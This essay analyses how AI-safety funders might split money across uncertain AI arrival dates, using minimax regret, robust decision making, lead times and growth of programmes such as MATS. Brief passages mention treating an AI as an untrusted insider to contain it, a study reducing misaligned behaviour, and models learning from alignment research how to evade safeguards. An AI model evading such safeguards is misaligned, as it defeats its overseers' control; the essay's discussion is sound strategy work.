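Diminishing returns account for some of the splitting in that example. The economist Charles Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, sets out a stronger result, which holds without them. Take a planner who divides a population between treatments A and B without knowing which is better. If M(B) is the most by which B could turn out to beat A, and M(A) the most by which A could beat B, minimax regret gives B the share

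$$\frac{M(B)}{M(A)+M(B)} .$$

This lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever either treatment might be better. A planner who maximises expected value would give everyone the same treatment, except in an exact tie.

Suppose each unit of the board's money did as much good as the previous unit spent on the same work, so that short-timeline work produced 20*a* if AI came early and the rest produced 10(1 − *a*) if it came late. Maximizing expected value would put everything into short-timeline work if the chance of early arrival were above one in three, and nothing if it were below. Minimax regret would put two thirds there whatever the probability. That split loses much more than before, giving up a third of the maximum expected value at a 20 percent chance of early arrival and a sixth at 50 percent.

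An earlier paper, *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009), uses an invented disease to show the appeal of splitting. Everyone in a community has caught "x-pox", which is fatal if untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the people, half are sure to survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either option.

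The comparison with AI is imperfect because half the community can survive x-pox, whereas an AI takeover would happen to everyone. Splitting the money buys only some chance of success at each arrival date, and may lower the overall chance of avoiding takeover. Manski acknowledges a similar limit in climate policy. Governments could try different carbon policies on different firms, but they couldn't confine the consequences to those firms because everyone shares one climate.

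### Robust decision making

The RAND method, called robust decision making, is broader than either rule. According to Lempert and Popper, it came out of work in the early 1990s on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies, where forecasts were a poor basis for policy. They call a strategy robust if it performs reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, judged by the values of the different people involved. They usually measure performance by regret, but look for small regret in many futures instead of minimising the largest regret.

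Analysts begin by listing the available strategies, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the ways of judging success, and the relationships that connect them. A computer uses these to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios. People propose a strategy that looks robust, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails. They then revise the strategy or decide that those futures are too unlikely to worry about, and search again. When Lempert and his co-authors tried this on global sustainable development, they found no fixed near-term strategy that was robust, so they turned to strategies that adjust as new information comes in. The process gives decision-makers a strategy and a description of the futures in which it does badly.

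An even split across short, medium and long timelines is a natural candidate to test. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity*, a post summarising work by Georg Pflug and colleagues, reports that equal shares come close to maximising the lowest expected value when every option is highly and similarly ambiguous. But people know much more about the AI systems and companies of 2028 than about those of 2045, so work for the two dates isn't similarly ambiguous, and the result doesn't establish that an even split is best here.

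The board can test the even split by finding the probabilities at which it performs poorly. In the square-root example, the split stays within 10 percent of the best possible expected value as long as the chance of early arrival is between about 15 and 59 percent. Both halves of the board have estimates inside that range, so they can accept the split without agreeing on a probability, and they know to reconsider if evidence points to a probability outside it. This seems more useful than a rule that returns a single number, because the board can debate whether the chance of early arrival is as high as 59 percent instead of how much weight to give regret.

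*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, comes closest to applying this approach to AI timelines. Language models wrote most of the text under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it. The report separates policies worth pursuing whenever AGI arrives from those that make sense only on particular timelines, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements or a wait-and-see approach to jobs. For security measures, it recommends assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building AI evaluation capacity too early. This is a regret argument, but the report does not estimate how large either mistake would be.

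A limited search found no published study that calculates regrets for a range of AI timeline distributions, though some work addresses related questions. In *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, Cotton-Barratt (2017) asked how uncertainty about timelines should affect the portfolio, but he offered his talk as a way to frame the problem, not an answer. The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) discusses a proposed question about a "minimum viable timeline" for radically transformative AI and treats it as a problem of deciding under deep uncertainty.

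### Sensitivity to what is on the list

Regret compares an allocation with the best alternative, so it depends on which alternatives the board has listed. Suppose the board can fund only one of two projects. An emergency plan would do 10 units of good if AI comes early and 4 if it comes late, and a training programme would do 5 and 8. The plan's largest regret is 4 and the programme's is 5, so the board picks the plan. Then someone proposes founding a new academic field, which would do nothing if AI comes early and 12 units of good if it comes late. The plan's largest regret rises to 8, the programme's stays at 5, and the new field's is 10. The board now picks the programme instead of the plan, although the only change was the addition of an option it rejects.

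Maximising expected value never causes such reversals. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats them as a sign that the person choosing perceives ambiguity, which makes them less embarrassing but no easier for a board to explain to applicants. It also isn't clear which options belong on the list. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, ask whether it should include opportunities that have already passed. A funder in 2032 who regrets not founding a field in 2026 may choose differently from one who considers only the options still open. Looking for thresholds, as in the test of the even split, reduces this dependence on the list but doesn't remove it, because "within 10 percent of the best" still depends on which listed option is best.

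The choice of scenarios can matter even more. Suppose a board member adds one in which AI arrives within months, and emergency work with a share *c* of the budget would do $40\sqrt{c}$ units of good. Minimax regret then allocates 63 percent of the money to that scenario, 34 percent to the original early scenario and 3 percent to the late one. This split stays the same even if everyone agrees that the new scenario has only a one in a thousand chance, whereas maximizing expected value would then give it almost nothing. Sarma and colleagues similarly worry that arguments based on the harm of being unprepared can justify almost any level of precaution if people take them to extremes.

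On the EA Forum, a reader of *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty* objected that the choice of worst cases is arbitrary. The author agreed that wildly unrealistic cases would be counterproductive, but said that relevant ones can be found using existing methods and some judgement calls. Lempert and his co-authors count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it. This is a weak filter, and the arrival of advanced AI within months would probably pass it. They recommend including doubtful scenarios at first, then examining any that drive the result. A board that did so would quickly discover that it was allocating most of its money to one remote possibility.

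### Limits on the credible probabilities

A funder who applies minimax regret to the scenarios without probabilities ignores evidence about arrival dates. In the example, the rule gives an allocation of 0.64 whether the chance of early arrival is 1 percent or 99 percent. At 1 percent, that allocation loses 38 percent of the expected value. People facing deep uncertainty usually know something, and those who can't agree on a probability can often agree on a range.

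The funder can apply the rule to such a range. For each probability in the range, the funder calculates how far each allocation's expected value falls short of the best possible at that probability, then picks the allocation whose largest shortfall is smallest. In the example, the funder only needs to check the two ends of the range.

| Credible chance of early arrival | Share for early work | Largest expected shortfall, in units of good |
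|---|---|---|
| 0–100% | 64% | 4.0 |
| 10–30% | 20% | 0.3 |
| 20–50% | 52% | 0.5 |
| 40–80% | 88% | 0.4 |

Even fairly loose limits on the probabilities change the allocation a great deal and make the largest possible mistake much smaller. For the board's range of 20 to 50 percent, minimax regret gives 52 percent to early work and averaging the two forecasts gives 54 percent. With the two rules this close, the evidence behind the limits matters much more than the choice of rule.

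Limits on a probability cause another problem when they come from a group. Lempert and his co-authors list faults that the statistician Leonard Savage found in his own rule, minimax regret, including that a view counts equally however many people hold it and that participants can gain by lying. Suppose nine board members give early arrival a 20 percent chance and one gives it 95 percent. Minimax regret over the two forecasts puts 80 percent of the money into early work, although nine of the ten members would put in 20 percent. Averaging the ten forecasts would put in 37 percent. Under minimax regret, a member who wants more early work can get it by exaggerating the chance of early arrival.

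Weighting the distributions by how well the evidence supports them would limit that power. Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, propose a rule that multiplies each distribution's expected regret by such a weight. If the original board gave its 50 percent forecast half the weight of its 20 percent forecast, the share for early work would fall from 52 to 46 percent. But this rule again requires agreement on weights, which is what made averaging difficult.

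The allocation can also change as evidence arrives. Manski's 2009 paper describes a school district that knows pupils complete 2.7 years of high school on average and is considering a new summer programme. Results under the programme could at first be anything from 0 to 4 years, so the district would enrol 32.5 percent of pupils to minimise its maximum regret. As results from the first pupils narrow that range, the share rises to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent. A funder could similarly revise the limits on its timeline probabilities every year, although the evidence would have to come from AI progress rather than the projects it funds.

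### When the payoffs are uncertain too

The 20 and the 10 in the example are guesses, and probably worse ones than the probabilities, since nobody runs forecasting tournaments on how much good a safety grant would do in 2028. If short-timeline work would do at most 10 units of good, maximising expected value at a 20 percent chance of early arrival means giving it 6 percent of the budget. If it would do at most 30, its share rises to 36 percent. Under minimax regret over the two bare scenarios, the share changes less, from 50 to 71 percent, which is a modest point in favour of minimax regret.

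However, minimax regret has an awkward consequence when the funder knows only that the payoff lies between 10 and 30. The largest regret then comes from the top of the range, so the rule gives early work 71 percent, as if the payoff were known to be 30. A funder maximising expected value would use the average of about 20 and leave the allocation unchanged. Under minimax regret, advocates of a type of work can therefore attract more money by being vaguer about how much it might achieve, as long as nobody challenges the upper limit.

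The better response is to vary the payoffs along with the probabilities, as the RAND method does. For every probability in the board's range of 20 to 50 percent, and every payoff for early work from 10 to 30, the even split loses at most about 14 percent of the best possible expected value. The loss is largest when the probability and the payoff are both at their lowest. A board member who firmly believes both of those values could reasonably object to the even split, but the others have little to gain from arguing further.

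## Work that is useful whatever the arrival date

A board that can't agree on when AI will arrive may still agree on projects worth funding whatever the date. People call such projects "robust", but they use the word in three senses. A robust project may be the best use of money at every arrival date, good at every date but never the best, or good on average but useless at some dates.

Let $V_i(t)$ be the good that project *i* would do with the funder's whole budget if AI arrived in year *t*, and let *b* be the least that the funder would accept. The project is best at every date if, for every rival *j* and every *t*,

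$$V_i(t) \ge V_j(t) .$$

It is good at every date if, for every *t*,

$$V_i(t) \ge b ,$$

and it is good on average if

$$\sum_t p_t V_i(t) \ge b .$$

Board members who disagree about timelines can agree to fund a project that is good at every arrival date, because that judgment doesn't depend on how likely each date is. They may not be able to agree on a project that is good only on average, since the average depends on those probabilities.

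The next table gives invented values for four projects. The averages use a 30 percent chance of arrival in 2028, 40 percent in 2035 and 30 percent in 2045. The funder wants a value of at least 5.

| Project | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan for today's leading companies | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Support for junior politicians | 1 | 9 | 4 | 5.1 |
| New research field | 0 | 6 | 12 | 6.0 |
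| Government testing centre | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |

No project is best at every date, and this is probably usual, because a project designed for one date can leave out everything that doesn't help then. Only the testing centre scores at least 5 at every date. The new field does well on average despite doing nothing in 2028, but that depends on the probabilities. If they change to 60, 25 and 15 percent, the field's average falls to 3.3 and the emergency plan's rises to 6.9, while the centre's barely changes. Most real projects that people call robust are at best like the testing centre.

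A funder can test the claim that a project is useful whatever the arrival date by writing down what the project would achieve if AI arrived in 2028, 2035 or 2045, and what each answer depends on. The conditions matter because an advocate can find something encouraging to say about almost any project at any date. For example, if a project would still help in 2045 provided the United States leads AI development, stating that condition lets the funder ask how likely American leadership is.

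### Five candidates

The table below applies the test to five kinds of work that could plausibly be robust. The entries are judgements, and those for 2045 are the least certain.

| Work | If AI arrives in 2028 | If AI arrives in 2035 | If AI arrives in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government policy capacity | A small expert staff can advise, with little time to build anything new | Experienced staff can write and enforce rules | Valuable if the United States leads or has to negotiate with whoever does |
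| Security at AI developers | Makes the first transformative systems harder to steal | Methods last, but protection at companies that fell behind is wasted | Depends on whether the leading project adopts the methods |
| Independent evaluation and incident reporting | Gives some warning, using today's evaluators | Adds a long record of accidents and better-tested legal powers | Depends on access to the leading project |
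| Defence against pandemics | Few new defences are ready | Several years of lower risk | More than a decade of lower risk |
| Alignment methods that fit current training | Developers can use them directly | Useful if training still works in a similar way | Probably outdated, though some ideas may survive |

Because it is uncertain which policies will turn out to be right, Caleb Watney argues in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026) for building government institutions that can learn and change course. He is starting a team at Coefficient Giving for the same purpose. He favours policies that are "robustly good across as many timelines as possible", such as a well-funded federal centre for testing advanced AI, which he thinks has essentially no downside and would cost about $84 million a year. Its staff could tell the government how fast AI was progressing, which would be useful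 whether it was progressing very fast or hardly at all.

Watney also expects policy to change in bursts. The United States created the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001, and NASA within a year of the Soviet launch of Sputnik. If a crisis creates a similar opening for AI policy, legislators will use whatever proposals already exist, so he wants people to work out the details in advance. A well-prepared bill can keep much of its value until the opening comes, but it achieves nothing if transformative AI arrives without a crisis beforehand, or too soon after one for Congress to act.

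In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on expertise, information and the legal authority to act later. They warn that recruiting scarce experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the risks are unmistakable will probably start too late. For the same reason, a programme that began today might not achieve much by 2028. Watney suggests trying to build technical institutions outside government, where they may grow faster, and attaching them to the bureaucracy if needed.

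Winter and Bullock concede that most of their proposals would be redundant if AI progress stalled. They think the stakes are high enough to justify the spending even if there is a 95 percent chance of wasting it. Their argument is that the policies are good on average, which could be true even if the policies did nothing for most possible arrival dates.

The recent history of the American testing centre suggests that such capacity may not last. The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his successor resigned a few months later.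 In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, while others fear political interference with its findings.

A bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding would make the centre harder for a future administration to close. A House committee approved the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but that is only an early step in passing it.

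Suppose each presidential inauguration brings a 30 percent chance that the incoming administration dismantles the capacity it inherits. Capacity built in 2027 would have a 49 percent chance of surviving to the end of 2035, after two inaugurations, and a 17 percent chance of surviving to the end of 2045, after five. Legislation and bipartisan support would improve those odds, and a later government could rebuild what was lost. Still, a funder who wants this capacity to exist in 2045 should expect to keep paying to defend it.

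Government capacity also depends on officials listening to the experts, whenever advanced AI arrives. Funding it protects a donor against being wrong about timelines, but the donor could still be wrong about whether officials will listen.

### Security, evaluation and pandemics

Security at AI developers should matter whenever AI arrives, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run a copy of it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans for preventing such theft. The company wants to limit how many people can access the weights without anyone else's approval. Engineers would work through special interfaces, which the company could harden against attack. The plan also treats the AI itself as an untrusted insider, so some of the same controls would help contain a system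 whose aims differ from its developer's.

Over longer periods, the company a funder helps to protect may not be the one that builds transformative AI. If today's leaders have fallen behind by 2035, work on methods that any developer can adopt will have held its value better than work to secure one company's network. If a Chinese company leads in 2045, American security standards may protect very little of what matters.

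Independent evaluation could help even if transformative AI arrives early, because groups such as METR are already doing it. Today's tests will probably be far too easy for the systems of 2035, but a record of accidents and near misses becomes more useful as it grows. Watney would like an AI equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Winter and Bullock say that an agency which starts collecting information only once transformative AI exists won't have the experience to handle it well. They think starting early would be a small burden on companies. By their account, a federal reporting rule proposed under President Biden and later abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

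How a reporting law defines the systems it covers affects how long the law stays useful. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock say this limit would have been more or less obsolete within months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have needed a new bill to change the limit, whereas a regulator with authority over the definition could have changed it much faster. Giving a regulator that authority makes the law's usefulness depend less on when advanced AI arrives, but it also gives more power to unelected officials.

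Defence against pandemics depends less than the other candidates on who builds AI or how they train it. Forethought thinks that early AI capabilities could raise the yearly risk of an engineered pandemic until superintelligence makes better protection possible. A defence that works throughout this period reduces the total risk more the longer the period lasts. Suppose the risk is 0.5 percent a year, and a programme that takes effect at the start of 2029 halves it. The programme would reduce the total risk by about 1.5 percentage points if the dangerous period ends at the start of 2035, and by about 3.8 points if it ends at the start of 2045.

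If transformative AI arrives in 2028, the programme will have done nothing by then to reduce pandemic risk. But the programme could be most valuable just after an early arrival, because AI might make pandemics easier to cause before anyone uses it to prevent them. Its value in that case depends on whether attackers or defenders benefit from AI first, and on how much equipment is already in place.

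### Mitigations that a laboratory could deploy at short notice

Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030. They therefore want their approach to be "anytime", meaning the company could put its mitigations in place quickly if necessary. They focus mainly on methods that developers can easily apply to current training methods. They accept that more foundational research might make AI safer still, but leave it out of the plan because it could take many years to produce results.

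An anytime approach is ready whenever someone needs it, but it may not work for every arrival date. Shah and colleagues' plan assumes that AI development will continue within the current paradigm, which relies on growing amounts of computation and data, on learning and search, and on better algorithms. Their argument that this will happen focuses on the five years to 2030. If progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, they expect the plan to fail fairly gracefully, because there will be less need for it. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate".

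This is still a sensible principle for a developer. A company that is unprepared for an arrival in 2028 may be unable to recover, while one that prepares for 2028 can make a new plan if the arrival comes later. Donors have less reason to follow the principle, since companies already have an incentive to fund methods that suit their current systems.

A company may also choose not to use a method that is ready. A commenter on *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety*, a forum post about the plan, welcomed the anytime design but thought that leaders' reluctance to accept moderately costly measures held back safety at Google DeepMind more than a lack of good plans did. The commenter said the same about Anthropic.

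In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Geodesic Research increased the share of positive writing about AI in pretraining data, the text a language model first learns from. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell from 45 to 9 percent, and the effect persisted through later stages of training. Making the change late in pretraining also worked, with little loss of capability. The method fits current training, and a developer could try it almost immediately, but it would be no use for a system that didn't learn from human writing.

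Technical advice can also go out of date without a change of paradigm. According to Watney, the consensus in AI safety two or three years ago was that pretraining data should include alignment research, so that models would understand what people wanted. The emerging view is now that it should be left out, because models can learn from it how to evade the safeguards it describes. Paying for people who can test such advice looks more robust than paying to promote any one piece of it.

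### How well work carries over to other dates

Greenblatt thinks that work aimed at short timelines usually transfers well to longer ones, and that work aimed at long timelines tends to transfer less well to shorter ones. One reason, according to Forethought, is that people working now on urgent problems form a research community that can move on to other problems if AI takes longer to arrive.

Ord doubts that projects designed around today's companies, leaders and technology will keep their value. Large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. He also thinks people should be more reluctant to say things now that would discredit them if AI took decades to arrive. If a campaign warned of disaster by 2028 and nothing happened, its organisers might find it harder to get a hearing in 2035, and the campaign would have harmed their later work. Greenblatt agrees that people working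 on short timelines should consider such harms, but thinks they are usually small.

The amount of transfer needed to justify early work depends on the chance of early arrival. Suppose a project aimed at an early date and one aimed at a late date would each do the same amount of good at their own date. Let *p* be the probability of early arrival and $\tau$ (tau) the share of the early project's value that survives if AI arrives late. If the late project would do nothing in the early case, the early project has the higher expected value when

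$$p + (1-p)\tau > 1-p, \quad\text{or}\quad \tau > \frac{1-2p}{1-p} .$$

If the chance of early arrival is 30 percent, the early project has to keep at least 57 percent of its value if AI arrives late, but at 50 percent, keeping any of that value is enough.

Greenblatt and Ord could both be right if the early project loses value gradually. A project aimed at 2028 that lost 7 percent of its value each year would keep 60 percent of it until 2035 but only 29 percent until 2045. At a 30 percent chance of early arrival, it would be worth more than a project aimed at 2035 but less than one aimed at 2045. If the early project had enough leverage to do 50 percent more good at its target date than the later one would at its own, it would need to keep only 24 percent of its value to match the later one, so it would be worth more in both comparisons.

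Older safety research provides mixed evidence about transfer. *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that researchers can test many alignment ideas on language models that they would otherwise have to apply to hypothetical superintelligent systems. One of its examples of progress is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's output to guide its training. Researchers demonstrated this technique on video games and simulated robots in 2017, and it remained useful after a large change in technology.

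Some early concepts have survived too. *What just happened*, a 2026 retrospective on alignment research, credits the field's early thinkers with the idea that a trained system can have goals separate from its training objective. It also says that early ideas about AGI predicted later developments much better than the standard thinking in machine learning did. Its author has spent years in the field and chose the examples with hindsight, so they don't show what fraction of the early ideas were useful.

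Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions, has carried over less well. An early contributor to the field wrote in a comment on the retrospective that it has little connection to aligning the AI systems now under development. Others replied that nobody has yet seriously attempted a simple theory of intelligence, and that such theories often seem impossible until someone finds them. If they are right, the work may still prove useful if advanced AI arrives late, but it has done little for the systems companies have built so far.

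This complicates Ord's advice. Agent foundations wasn't tied to any company, politician or training method, yet it has contributed less to today's systems than learning from human feedback, which researchers developed on the systems they had. Work that doesn't depend on current technology won't necessarily be useful when the technology changes. However, a few well-known cases aren't enough to show how often work transfers to later systems, and nobody chose these projects because they expected AI to arrive at a particular time.

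The retrospective also gives a reason not to see a larger research community as purely beneficial. It argues that people and ideas from alignment contributed significantly to scaling up language models and to ChatGPT, which sped up the technology they had hoped to make safe. A commenter suggested that advancing capabilities was easier than advancing alignment, and that a much better balance may not have been feasible. Either way, a funder who counts on a research community moving to other problems should consider which problems its members are likely to choose.

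### The cost of robustness

A project that suits every date may be worse at each one than a specialised project. Let *S* be the good that a specialised project does at its own date, which has probability *p*, and suppose it keeps a share $\tau$ of that value at other dates. A general project that does *G* at every date has the higher expected value if

$$\frac{G}{S} > p + (1-p)\tau .$$

Suppose a specialised project is built for an arrival date that has a 40 percent chance of being right, and its work is useless at any other date. A general project is then the better choice if it is more than 40 percent as valuable as the specialised one would be at its own date. That threshold rises to 70 percent if the specialised work keeps half its value at other dates. So if Greenblatt is right about how well early work transfers, funders should set a higher bar for projects whose main attraction is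 that they suit every date.

Diminishing returns make work that is useful on any timeline even harder to justify, because a large funder can back several specialised projects instead of choosing one. The table uses the same four invented projects and assumes that their benefits can be added together.

| How the funder spends the budget | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the testing centre | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
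| Equal thirds on the three specialised projects, constant returns | 3.7 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Equal thirds on the three specialised projects, square-root returns | 6.4 | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| A quarter on each of the four projects, square-root returns | 8.5 | 12.5 | 11.5 |

The centre beats the specialised mix at every date if returns are constant, but the mix wins at every date if returns follow a square root. In the square-root case, funding all four projects does better than either. A donor too small to affect returns therefore has a good reason to give everything to the centre, while a large funder should support both the centre and specialised work.

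## Lead times and the option to change course

A large funder that backs both general and specialised projects still has to decide when to start each one. Some projects take years to have any effect, and AI may arrive first. A project's lead time is the wait between starting it and its having its effect. If $F(L)$ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within *L* years, a project with that lead time, which would do *V* units of good if it finished in time, is worth

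$$V\,\bigl(1-F(L)\bigr) .$$

Ord works this out for a book, allowing about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then wait at least another year for it to influence people. He gives a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within that time, which leaves the book with 80 percent of its expected value. After publishing *The Precipice*, about risks to humanity's survival, he thought there wasn't time to write another book. He still thinks there may not be, but no longer considers that a strong reason not to try.

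The discount is steeper for people who expect AI sooner. Under Greenblatt's forecast for fully automated AI research, the same book would keep only half its value. Each year of delay lowers the share it keeps by about 10 percentage points under his forecast and about 5 under Ord's. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, a project that takes effect at the end of 2027 would keep between 35 and 65 percent of its value, unless something slows AI down.

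Ord lists other projects that tend to take years to pay off, such as founding an organisation or a research field, building a movement, doing foundational research, training promising students, finishing a PhD, changing careers, or working one's way up in a government or a large company. Most of these do less good than quicker options if one counts only the next three years. But a 20 percent discount is small compared with the differences in value between projects. A slow project that keeps 80 percent of its value is better than a quick one if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good once finished. One that keeps half its value would have to do more than twice as much. Ord says a person's best option is often several times better than the next best. He guesses that if the best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for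 timelines.

But that 80 percent figure gives every arrival date equal weight. Suppose work has three times as much leverage if AI arrives within five years, the ratio Levin used for his earliest period. A project that is ready immediately then has an expected value of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, while the book has an expected value of 0.8. The book keeps 57 percent of its value instead of 80 percent, and has to be 1.75 times as good as the quick project to match it. Ord accepts that the present neglect of AI safety favours direct work now, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

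The formula undervalues projects that do some good before their lead time ends. A doctoral student publishes papers before graduating, and a new organisation may produce useful work in its first year. A funder can correct for this by splitting a project into parts, each with its own lead time.

### The case for starting with short timelines

Delaney thinks it is easier to switch from preparing for AI to arrive early to preparing for it to arrive late than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to make a new plan. One of his readers concluded that people should do the work for short timelines now and the work for long timelines later, if there is still time.

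Suppose a team could write an emergency plan or build a research field, and will have time for both if AI comes late. Only the order is undecided. The plan does *S* units of good if AI comes early, provided the team does it first. In a late arrival, the field is worth $L_1$ if the team starts it now and $L_2$ if it starts after finishing the plan. Assume the plan's value in a late arrival is the same in either order. With a probability *p* of early arrival, the plan should come first if

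$$pS > (1-p)(L_1-L_2) .$$

The right-hand side contains only what the field loses by waiting. If the field loses nothing, the plan should come first, however unlikely an early arrival is. If the field loses 10 percent and *p* is 30 percent, the plan should come first as long as it would do at least 23 percent as much good in its own scenario as the field would in its own.

So the argument is strong if waiting does little harm. It also assumes that people and money can move to the later work, and that the people deciding where they go will find out in time that a move is needed.

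### What the later work loses by waiting

Some work is more valuable when done later. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people see distant problems poorly. Someone who spends ten years on a specific safety problem may find that it was the wrong problem, that others would have solved it anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Surveyed experts' median estimate for roughly human-level AI was then 2040, so he was thinking about waits of decades.

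AI itself may reduce the disadvantages of waiting. Some strategists want to leave questions about the later stages of the transition until AI has multiplied the capacity for research a hundredfold. Ord replied that this is a reason to do less of the work now, but not to stop it altogether. If there is a 50 percent chance that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, work on it now loses about half its value. With logarithmic returns, the question should then get half as much effort as an equally important one that AI won't reach in time. At a 90 percent chance, it should get a tenth as much. Another reply was that thinking is unusually easy to postpone, whereas monitoring for pandemics and building coalitions involve delays that extra intelligence can't easily remove.

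The work that suffers most from waiting is work that grows. Ord included investing money, raising funds and recruiting people who go on to recruit others. Suppose a unit invested in building a field grows by 20 percent a year, close to the rate at which staff numbers in technical AI safety grew between 2010 and 2025. After ten years it has become $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2 units. If the funder starts three years later, it has become $1.2^7$, or about 3.6 units, by the same date. The delay has cost 42 percent. In general, a delay of *d* years at growth rate *g* costs

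$$1-(1+g)^{-d} ,$$

whatever the arrival date, provided the growth continues until then. At 10 percent growth the three-year delay costs 25 percent, and at 25 percent growth it costs 49 percent.

These figures assume that the new unit grows as fast as the whole field, an assumption that is the weak point of Cotton-Barratt's growth model too. They also assume that growth doesn't level off, whereas Ord expected a movement to grow more slowly once it had reached the people who were easiest to interest. Suppose the invested unit stops growing when it has tripled, after about six years. A unit invested three years later triples by year nine, so if AI arrives in year ten, the field is equally large either way. But the field that started late will have had three fewer years at full size and will have done about 39 percent less work in total. The plateau therefore removes the loss from investing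 late if a funder needs many experts when AI arrives, but only a little of it if the funder needs a large body of research.

A funder who starts three years late can also catch up by investing more, but needs 1.73 units to reach the size that one unit would have reached without the delay. Donors may be able to afford this, since they expect to have much more money later, but extra money can't always replace the lost years. If research has to go through stages that each build on the last, doubling the number of researchers won't halve the time. Ord was least sure about this effect, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years. Training and better organisation also do more good the earlier they happen, because people have longer to use the improvement. Finding out that the whole effort is heading in the wrong direction is also more useful early on.

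With a 42 percent loss and a 30 percent chance of early arrival, the plan should come first only if it would do at least 98 percent as much good in an early arrival as a field started now would in a late one. The order hardly matters if the two are equally valuable, but the plan should clearly come first if the greater leverage of early work makes it three times as valuable. Compounding therefore greatly weakens the argument, but doesn't refute it for someone who accepts that much leverage.

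### A training programme that grew

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs people who want to enter AI safety research with experienced mentors. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger cites it as an example of how the effects of early grants compound. The funder's first grant to MATS was $250,000 in 2019, when the programme was a side project of some students connected with a Stanford group. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows.

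MATS began in late 2021. Its fifth cohort had 63 scholars, according to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, and it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, so cohorts roughly doubled in size each year on average. By the summer 2026 application round, it had supported more than 500 researchers, and about a tenth of its alumni had co-founded organisations or research teams, according to *Applying to MATS*. Its alumni are now a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest AI companies. A funder who had waited until 2022 to support this kind of training would have missed the cheapest years of MATS's growth.

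But the programme received much more money after the first $250,000. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, gave another $195,000 under the MATS name, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* lists about $1 million more for the second cohort. For the third, it paid about $2 million to one partner organisation and $1.5 million to another. It gave $1.2 million for the fourth, and Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) lists another $2.6 million that November. Including the first grant, the total is about $8.7 million, roughly 35 times the original amount. Much of the growth came from the later money, so crediting all of it to the first grant overestimates that grant's return.

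It is also unclear how many alumni would have entered the field without the programme. MATS reports that 75 percent of those who took part before 2026 now work on AI alignment, transparency or security. But it accepts only 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and many people that capable might have entered the field by another route.

Most importantly, Berger chose MATS because it succeeded. He says many of the funder's most important grantees didn't look important at first, so they were hard to tell apart in advance from the ones that went nowhere. If one early grant in ten grows like this and the others achieve nothing, the average return is a tenth of what MATS suggests. To estimate the average, someone would have to follow up every grant from a given period. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, tried this for two years of grants from a fund concerned with humanity's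 long-term prospects, but relied mainly on public information and consulted few other people. It is much easier for an outsider working that way to see whether a project still exists than whether it did any good.

MATS took years to build, but it can now train a new fellow fairly quickly. The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and an extension may add another 6 to 12 months. Someone who starts in January 2027 could finish both between October 2027 and the following spring. Funding an established training programme therefore counts as work for fairly short timelines, while spending the same money to found a new one might achieve little before 2030.

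### Whether people and money can move

Unspent money is the easiest resource to redirect. Ord also lists political influence, committed supporters and earning power as resources that people can use for whatever turns out to matter. Specialists are harder to redirect. Someone who has spent three years learning how a particular company runs its data centres may be good at security research for later systems, but has no special advantage in building a research community in China.

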